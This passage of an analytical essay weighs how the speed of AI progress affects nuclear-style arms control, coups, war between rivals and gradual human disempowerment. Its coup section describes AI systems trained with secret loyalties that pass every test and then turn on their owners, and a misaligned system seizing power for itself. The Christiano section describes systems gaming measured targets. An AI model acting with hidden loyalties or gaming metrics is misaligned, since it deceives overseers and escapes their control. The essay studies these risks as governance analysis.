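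Rivalry was a deeper obstacle to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept it in any form, since he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Truman administration was hardly more willing. Many American policymakers saw the bomb as their defence against a larger Soviet army, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

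The monopoly also made a fair exchange difficult to design. Any plan needed stages, and the side that acted first would be exposed if the other withdrew. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to play. Inspection carried a similar risk, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb would also have learned where to strike. Soviet leaders also regarded foreign inspectors as a threat in themselves.

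Later treaties support the inspection explanation. The 1963 ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries kept testing underground, and the United States carried out 230 tests between 1965 and 1969, more than in the five years before. The NPT requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in those that have them. The 1972 missile limits relied on satellites, which neither side had in 1946. The superpowers did not agree to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites until a 1987 treaty.

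Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to produce the failure, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. Later treaties became possible because Stalin had died, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each could now destroy the other. These conditions arrived close together, so no one can tell how much each contributed. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, emphasises the last of them, arguing that mutual vulnerability gave both superpowers a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

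### Would a slower arms race have helped?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1970s study *The Baruch Plan* opens by observing that the plan failed and an arms race followed. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the negotiations. Slower progress would not have removed their mistrust, though it could have left fewer weapons in existence by the time governments were ready to agree.

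If the American stockpile had taken twice as long to double after 1946, it would have held about 480 warheads during the Cuban missile crisis instead of the actual 25,540. A war with 480 warheads would still have killed many millions of people, so the danger would not have fallen in proportion. The clearest gain would have been in technical safety, because engineers would have had far fewer weapons to fit with locks and better switches.

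A slower Soviet programme might also have left the decision to Stalin's successors. He died in March 1953, and if the Soviet Union had still been without the bomb, they might have bargained differently. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that they might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died as early as 1945. But a longer American monopoly would have given supporters of a preventive attack more time to win the argument. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Truman did not attack partly because the public was tired of fighting, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that support for preventive war grew after 1950.

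### How far the analogy with AI holds

Few actors had to agree on nuclear weapons. For most of the period two states mattered far more than the rest, and only five had tested a bomb by 1970. Companies in several countries build most advanced AI, and they compete for customers as well as for security. Still, fewer parties would need to agree than this suggests, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, though the two have only begun to talk about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also think relations among today's great powers are less zero-sum than in 1946, which would make agreement easier.

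Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and large plants, and their tests shake the ground, whereas AI models are files that anyone can copy. Several writers in Hatz's review therefore want to control advanced chips, which a state can count and which come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and the nuclear case has no equivalent of model weights released to the public. In a more hopeful 2023 study of arms control, Mauricio Baker argues that the problems of verification could shrink to a size that nuclear negotiators have handled before, if somebody develops the methods early. The satellites that made the 1972 limits possible are a reason to take this argument seriously.

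Commercial interests make AI harder to control. Nobody was making money from nuclear power in 1946, and the first power stations to supply a public grid opened in the mid-1950s, so the Acheson–Lilienthal group could propose international ownership of an industry that hardly existed. A similar proposal for AI would take products away from millions of paying users and face opposition from investors, who had no comparable stake in uranium.

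Nuclear weapons and AI both improved quickly, but nuclear powers eventually had less to gain from more weapons. Once a country could retaliate after any attack, further warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. Continuing improvement also makes rules harder to write. The NPT could define a nuclear power by whether it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, a test that will never need updating. Negotiators on the EU's AI Act chose a computing threshold, and within three years outsiders were asking the Commission to revise it.

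Hatz notes that the destruction of Hiroshima produced a degree of agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons that AI has never had. AI may instead produce smaller warnings, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Whether such warnings help depends on who hears about them. The American government kept the engineer's conclusion about the North Carolina bombs secret until 2013, so legislators who set nuclear policy in the 1960s could not learn from it. Companies that redact their risk reports can cause the same problem.

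The nuclear case is good evidence that international limits can lag far behind a technology even when experts warn early and a plan is ready. It is weaker evidence that more time would produce an agreement. It also suggests that late rules can still be worth having. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do, though alliances and cost may have limited the spread as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

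### What survival hides

The world avoided nuclear war from 1949 to 1970, but that does not prove it can tolerate a slow response. Large arsenals on alert are a state hazard, so each year brought another chance of war. If that chance was 3% a year, the world had a 53% chance of getting through those 21 years, and at 5% it had a 34% chance. The method that gave a 14% limit for 20 uneventful AI releases gives a limit of 13% a year for 21 years without nuclear war.

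The near misses suggest that luck played some part in avoiding nuclear war. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, reported that the president put the odds of war over Cuba at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On 27 October 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Each account depends on the memory of a few people.

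Survival also affects how people write this history. If the crisis had ended in nuclear war, any survivors would have described the 14 years without a hotline as a fatal delay. People who study the period today are looking at a delay that the world survived. They can still learn why the responses were slow, since the causes would have been the same in either case, but they learn much less about how dangerous the delay was.

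### Recombinant DNA, where scientists moved first

Biologists agreed in the 1970s to the kind of voluntary restraint that Szilard had failed to secure from physicists in 1939. In 1972 and 1973, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of their colleagues worried that the bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

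In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, about three years after the first successful copying of recombinant DNA and less than two years after Berg's letter. Scientists also used the pause to breed a safer, weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience showed that the risks were lower than feared.

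The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, and many of them depended on one funder that could withhold grants. They lost little by postponing an experiment, and the technique had barely reached industry. Genentech, the first major company to use it, was founded only in April 1976. The NIH rules bound only research the agency funded, much like current US rules on DNA screening, and private laboratories followed them voluntarily. The feared harms never appeared, so the moratorium was never tested against a danger that somebody had strong reasons to create.

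The Asilomar conference did not address military work. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after the conference, but secretly expanded a weapons programme that used the new genetic methods. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

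## Seizure of power and war: what speed does to rivals

The danger of a seizure of power or war depends mainly on how far one group's AI is ahead of everyone else's, whereas the danger from misuse or loss of control depends on how capable AI is compared with people's defences. Faster progress can widen one group's lead, and it leaves rivals less time to respond.

### The people a coup needs

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Soldiers have to obey, broadcasters have to read out the new government's statements, and officials have to turn up for work. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

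In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen.

- Loyal replacements: a head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, so nobody in the chain of command might refuse an order.
- Secret loyalties: the head of an AI company trains its systems to serve him in secret. The systems pass every test, armed forces and ministries buy them, and they turn on their owners when he tells them to.
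- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials are the only people with AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. They use it to build up power until they can take over.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about models that companies use only internally, gives an example of exclusive access. In it, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model, and some of them begin to use it for their own ends.

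Takeoff speed matters most for exclusive access to the most capable models. If time horizons double every four months, internal models that are two months ahead of the public ones give a company's staff only a 1.4-fold advantage in time horizon. If AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same two-month lead gives them a fourfold advantage, while legislators and courts still work at their old speed. Secret loyalties in models would also be harder to detect, because auditors would have less time with each model.

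Replacing an army with machines takes years even if AI research takes months, because somebody has to build the machines and the army has to buy them. A slower takeoff gives a parliament more time to forbid this, but the extra time helps only if somebody writes the rules, and each purchase may look like ordinary modernisation.

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, and the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. AI could also make coups harder. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with one, and a model, unlike a soldier, has no family to threaten. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training, along with audits for secret loyalties and access to the strongest models for several independent parties. The audits and shared access matter because whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals.

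In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them and could not easily have people control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If that is right, a coup attempt also makes loss of control more likely, particularly in a fast takeoff, when the plotters' AI would be new and barely tested.

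### What a four-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every twelve months, a developer four months ahead of the next is 2^(4/12), or 1.26, times as capable. If capability doubles every four months, the same lead makes it twice as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

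The table assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind at any pace of progress, which is plausible if followers catch up by copying. If they have to repeat the research, slower progress lengthens the lead in months, as it lengthens the adaptation buffer, but leaves the factor unchanged. Slower progress would then give everyone longer to react to the gap without narrowing it.

The gap can also grow by itself if progress speeds up for the leader first. Suppose that the doubling time falls from four months to one when AI becomes able to do all the research. By the time a follower four months behind reaches that point, the leader has doubled its capability four more times and is 16 times as capable as the follower, up from twice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a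 year. At that pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He reckoned a technological lead of about 30 years would have been enough in the past. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a leader could make such an advantage permanent, for instance by seizing sources of power that nobody has used yet, filing huge numbers of patents or shaping international rules.

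The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years but did not dominate the Soviet Union, which is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. A state also has to turn its lead in AI into weapons, factories or money before it gains power over other states, and factories take time to build. Kokotajlo's comparison works only if AI speeds up that conversion as much as it speeds up invention.

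### A sudden lead as a cause of war

A state that expects to lose the ability to defend itself has a reason to fight while it still can. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his co-authors, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, think AI will create this fear. If a rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

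Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights or bribing insiders to degrade its training. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Developers could not easily protect data centres by building them underground, which would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear in advance how it would likely respond at every stage, and to build data centres far from cities.

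Faster progress makes it harder to escalate in small steps. Suppose spies need three months to confirm that a rival has automated its research, and ministers need another month to choose a response. In those four months the rival's AI improves by 26% if capability doubles every twelve months, and sixteenfold if automation has cut the doubling time to one month. A government that expects a sixteenfold improvement can't safely wait to see whether mild sabotage works, so it has a reason to attack early, on weak evidence, or to begin with missiles.

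The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Satellites can see a missile launch within minutes, but a data centre that is automating AI research may look from outside like one that serves ordinary customers. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate, while under MAIM a state has to strike first without starting a war. Sabotage may not delay a rival for long. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide, but this means a state might blame its rival for an accidental failure.

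Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time. It could postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations, and the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspection. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it was complying. This would reduce the fear that inspectors would learn where to strike, a fear that also troubled the negotiators of the Baruch Plan in 1946. They acknowledge that the technology is speculative. Slower progress would give people more time to develop it.

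### Why slower progress may make rivalry worse

Slower progress also gives more companies and states time to catch up. That should make a coup harder, because a group with strong AI would face opponents who have it too. But more developers could also release something dangerous. If each of two developers has an independent 10% chance of deploying an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does is 19%. With ten such developers, it is 65%.

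A close race also leaves less room for caution. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and remain ahead, but one with a two-week lead cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought losing to a rival was worse.

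But slow progress doesn't guarantee many competitors. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* treats the speed of progress and the number of leading developers as separate variables. A government could also merge its country's developers into one project at any speed. A state that worries mainly about concentration can therefore try to reduce it directly, for example by buying military AI from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

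### The American lead over China

Most estimates put China's best models six to nine months behind America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI and adds two because American companies hold back their strongest models for longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their outputs (distillation).

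Other reports make the gap look smaller. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A gap of a few percent can be consistent with a lead of many months, because two models that both get nearly every question in a test right will have similar scores.

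David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If AI capability doubles every four months, each month of lead means about 19% more capability, compared with about 6% if it doubles every twelve months. Sacks's argument for hurrying is therefore strongest when everybody is already hurrying, and it would weaken if both sides slowed down.

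Slower progress by American companies alone might shrink their lead less than Sacks assumes, because Chinese developers benefit from following close behind. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, the Washington think tank, that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation removes about half of that lead. If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if the 13 months divide evenly among them, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

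The evidence for these figures is thin. IFP calibrated its estimate on a few distillation experiments, and other estimates vary a lot. The figures can soon be tested, because Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks and the defences hold, China should fall further behind over the next year.

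It is also uncertain whether China is racing towards the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two governments want, and notes that Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to make the country self-reliant in chips. A government that cares more about its own chip industry than about reaching superintelligence first would have less reason to exploit an American slowdown or sabotage an American project.

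### Talks and the incident channel

Supporters of slower progress argue that it gives governments time to receive warnings and reach agreements. American and Chinese leaders discussed a channel for AI emergencies in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Within about a month, the two governments were discussing an emergency channel again.

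In late September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The announcement came less than six months after Mythos, whereas the nuclear hotline opened 14 years after the first Soviet test. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

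Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. California's law normally gives developers 15 days to report, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days. If the US government learned of a similar attack on Chinese systems after 15 days, Beijing would have begun to respond long before Washington could explain it.

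Officials have continued to meet since September. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the US and Chinese defence departments held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, though the US announced no specific agreements. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the AI dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

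A communication channel also has to keep working during the crisis it is meant for. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little. A government can cut off communication in a day, so having years to set up a channel doesn't guarantee that it will work.

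Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly everything the United States and China can agree on now. He points out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. In 1946 the American lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons was so large that the two countries could not find a fair exchange. Slower AI progress gives diplomats more time but removes neither obstacle.

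### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence, which would require much more cooperation than an incident channel. Under its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as an argument for a treaty on computing power in place of voluntary promises by AI companies.

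Whether such a delay would make war less likely depends on the yearly risk of war during the wait. Suppose rivalry between the two countries carries a 3% chance of war each year until superintelligence arrives. Starting from 2026, the total chance of war is about 11% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 35% if it arrives in 2040. The delay reduces the total only if the treaty cuts the yearly risk below about 0.9%.

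The case for delay is stronger once the risk of losing control of AI is included. If the rush to 2030 also carried a 20% chance of losing control, and ten more years of work halved it, the delay would lower the combined risk as long as the yearly chance of war stayed below about 1.7%. None of these probabilities comes from evidence, and the calculation ignores any war that superintelligence itself might provoke. Still, a treaty would have to ease the rivalry as well as slow the technology. If governments delayed without such a treaty and each suspected the other of building in secret, the yearly risk of war could stay at 3% or rise.

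## Gradual disempowerment: the route that slow progress may worsen

If governments delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, companies, ministries and households could spend those ten years handing more and more work to the AI they already had. Extra time gives people a chance to prepare for most routes to catastrophe, but in gradual disempowerment it may be when they lose their influence.

### Why institutions serve people

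*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why most institutions serve people tolerably well. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so an economy or state that ruins its people loses the workers it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

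| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70% | Most work, then decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, and communities that adopt ruinous ones tend to fail | Making, choosing and passing on news, stories and companionship |
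| State | Governments rely on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and judges | Producing the taxable wealth, policing, drafting and interpreting laws |

The change could come about without anyone planning it, through decisions that are each sensible for whoever makes them. Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most office work. A firm whose managers check every AI decision is then slower than rivals whose managers do not, and it loses customers until it does the same or closes. Employers stop training people for work they expect to automate, and students stop choosing it, so fewer people can do the work and automation looks more necessary. Employers also pay social contributions for people but almost nothing comparable for AI systems.

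When people lose influence over one system, their influence over the others weakens too. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If voters ask the state to protect them from AI-made propaganda, they give officials more power over what people read. So Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check.

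People could stay well off, or even get richer, while deciding less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

The evidence about states comes partly from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Norway is an exception, having remained a democracy after it found oil. But its government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, so its history shows only that a democracy can survive losing part of its dependence on citizens.

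The argument also requires AI to match people at nearly every kind of mental work. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If people remain better at some large class of work, employers and governments will still need them.

### Two other accounts of a slow catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. With accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch nearly everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

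Kasirzadeh describes a path that ends in a crash, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one that could end in apparent prosperity, and speed affects the two differently. Suppose each disruption takes 10 points off a society's resilience, which starts at 100, and the society repairs 4 points a year. If a disruption comes every year, its resilience runs out after 17 years. If one comes every three years, the society recovers fully in between. Slower progress therefore helps a lot against damage that people can repair, but it helps less if, as Kulveit and colleagues think, competition keeps pushing in the same direction every year.

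Part one of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives another reason why people might lose control. AI systems learn by trial and error, which works best for goals that somebody can measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crimes, but the system could also succeed by discouraging people from reporting them. As organisations rely more on such systems, profits and crime figures improve while the things they are supposed to measure do not. People correct the targets for a while, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them, and they need automated systems, with targets of their own, to do the correcting. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

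### Three claims that people often merge

Discussions of this route tend to run together three claims.

- The process is gradual: people lose influence over years, with no sudden takeover.
- Slow progress allows it: the loss can happen even if AI improves only in small steps.
- Slow progress makes it worse: people lose more, or find the loss harder to reverse, than they would if AI improved quickly.

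Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh hold that disempowerment can be gradual and that slow progress allows it. Neither work claims that slow progress makes it worse, and parts of both suggest the opposite. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will outpace regulators, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario companies adopt AI too quickly for workers to retrain. Christiano rejects the claim that slow progress is worse. He writes that the problems he describes are "worse in worlds where progress is relatively fast", though he would still be scared if people had several years. He adds that very fast progress would make his scenario less likely, because the scenario assumes that AI is already in wide use, and that the same failure would instead happen inside one laboratory.

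So the idea that slow progress worsens gradual disempowerment is an inference from this literature, whose main writers lean toward the opposite view. Four mechanisms could make the idea true.

### Four ways in which slowness could do harm

The simplest way slower progress could worsen disempowerment is through longer exposure to each generation of AI. Suppose that the AI of a given year could do 40% of the work in an economy, and that each year organisations hand over a fifth of the portion that people still do. If a more capable generation arrives after two years, AI is doing 14% of all work by then. If it arrives after six years, AI is doing 30%. Slower progress therefore leaves people with less of the work at any given level of capability.

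At any given date, however, slower progress probably leaves people with more influence, because the later AI systems that would have taken over more tasks don't exist yet. Comparing dates is the right approach for estimating how much influence people will have in 2035, but anyone who fears that people will already be dependent on AI when superintelligence arrives should compare levels of capability. Six years is also long enough to pass and enforce a law like the EU's AI Act, so the longer exposure does the most harm if nobody uses the time.

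Slow erosion may also lack a single alarming event. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies did learn about spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but "slowly and painfully". These cases support the claim that people respond late to slow harms, but they do not show that people would have responded better to fast ones, since a fast change can pass the point of no return before alarm leads to action. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt them to deal with the underlying problem.

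The third mechanism is that dependence on AI becomes entrenched before anyone objects. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, "the ship has sailed", because people have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. Slow progress makes this dependence harder to reverse because more of the people who know how to do the work retire in the meantime. If careers last 40 years and workers are evenly spread in age, more than 92% of those people are still of working age three years after an occupation stops recruiting. After 20 years, half have retired.

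But fast progress also makes people dependent on AI. A student choosing a degree considers what AI will be able to do in five years, so the faster she expects it to improve, the sooner she gives up on a skill. Employers deciding whom to train reason the same way.

Competition between more actors is the weakest of the four reasons that slow progress might worsen gradual disempowerment. Slow progress lets more developers catch up, and a limit on AI works badly unless everybody accepts it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. But this pressure comes from the firms and states that use AI, and there are many of those however fast AI progresses. Ten law firms that buy AI from one supplier compete as hard as ten that buy it from ten suppliers.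 One supplier would be easier for a government to regulate, but also better placed to seize power.

### The same jobs lost over three years and over ten

For example, job losses might raise no alarm in an occupation with 1,000 workers where AI eliminates 400 jobs at an even pace. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.5% of the remaining workers retire each year, about what a 40-year career implies, and another 3.5% move to a different kind of work.

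| | Over three years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI eliminates | 400 | 400 |
| Workers who retire or move to other work | 156 | 492 |
| Workers whom employers dismiss | 244 | 2 |
| Newcomers whom employers hire | 0 | 94 |
| Newcomers they would have hired without AI | 180 | 600 |

Over ten years, ordinary turnover absorbs nearly all the job losses, which is far better for the people who already have these jobs. The people who lose out are the newcomers whom employers would otherwise have hired. They have no job to strike from and no employer to blame, and most will never know that AI played a part. By contrast, when employers dismiss a quarter of an occupation in three years, unions, newspapers and members of parliament hear about it.

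The ten-year case is this gentle only if workers can move to other jobs. If AI is eliminating those jobs too, and workers leave only by retiring, employers dismiss 195 people if the change takes ten years and 335 if it takes three. AI that replaces people across the whole economy would therefore cause visible distress at either speed, though less when progress is slow.

### How speed itself drives the erosion

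The gradual disempowerment literature gives the strongest reasons to think that faster progress makes this route worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe cultural "antibodies", the habits and suspicions that people develop after experiencing a harmful idea or technology. AI can produce and test new propaganda, conspiracy theories and artificial companions faster than people learn to recognise them. Customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests could disappear in a few years.

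Law has the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. Legislators would have to keep closing loopholes, as American officials had to with the chip controls, and that takes time.

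Gradual disempowerment would be slower than a takeover in days, but it may still take only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He puts most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. If AI took over most of the economy in five years, a government that began drafting a law in the first year might not be able to enforce it until the takeover was complete.

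A critical essay, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that the gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs might vote to interrupt it. The example of the 1,000 workers suggests that they are more likely to do so when the losses come fast. This is the best argument that slow progress is dangerous, but it holds only if voters still have enough power to stop the process when they become angry.

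### What the evidence on jobs and skills shows

In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, according to *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). A year earlier, the same researchers used payroll records to estimate a relative fall of 13%, and found that employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This pattern resembles the ten-year column of the table, in which employers keep their staff and stop recruiting.

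AI may not be the whole cause. Interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended around the time chatbots appeared, and both particularly affected software jobs. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit a whole company but not those that hit only its junior programmers.

Broader studies have found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work unaided. The 2026 survey of senior executives described earlier also suggests little effect.

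These results are reassuring about the present but are weaker evidence about whether gradual disempowerment will happen. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for humans. Wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. We would therefore expect healthy wages both under ordinary automation and in the early years of disempowerment. This makes the theory hard to test, and its supporters cannot count good wage figures as evidence for it.

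The evidence on skills is thinner. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic followed 2,000 Claude users and found that their sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly over six months, mainly among young adults. The study found no discernible link between how much they used Claude and their wellbeing. The participants had chosen to use Claude and rated themselves, and the company that sells it ran the study.

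*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides a more direct measurement, from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients in the three months before the centres adopted it, and in 22% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this doesn't prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. If the effect is real, experienced specialists can lose some of a skill within months, and slower AI progress would do little to prevent it.

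### The handover debate of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people who build AI began to argue in public about "handoverism", the idea that humans should eventually let AI take charge. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball that OpenAI published as the author's own view, claims that many people in the industry already expect this but rarely say so. Ball reasons, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that if AI systems can run a company better than people can, and human involvement only slows them down, the owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying.

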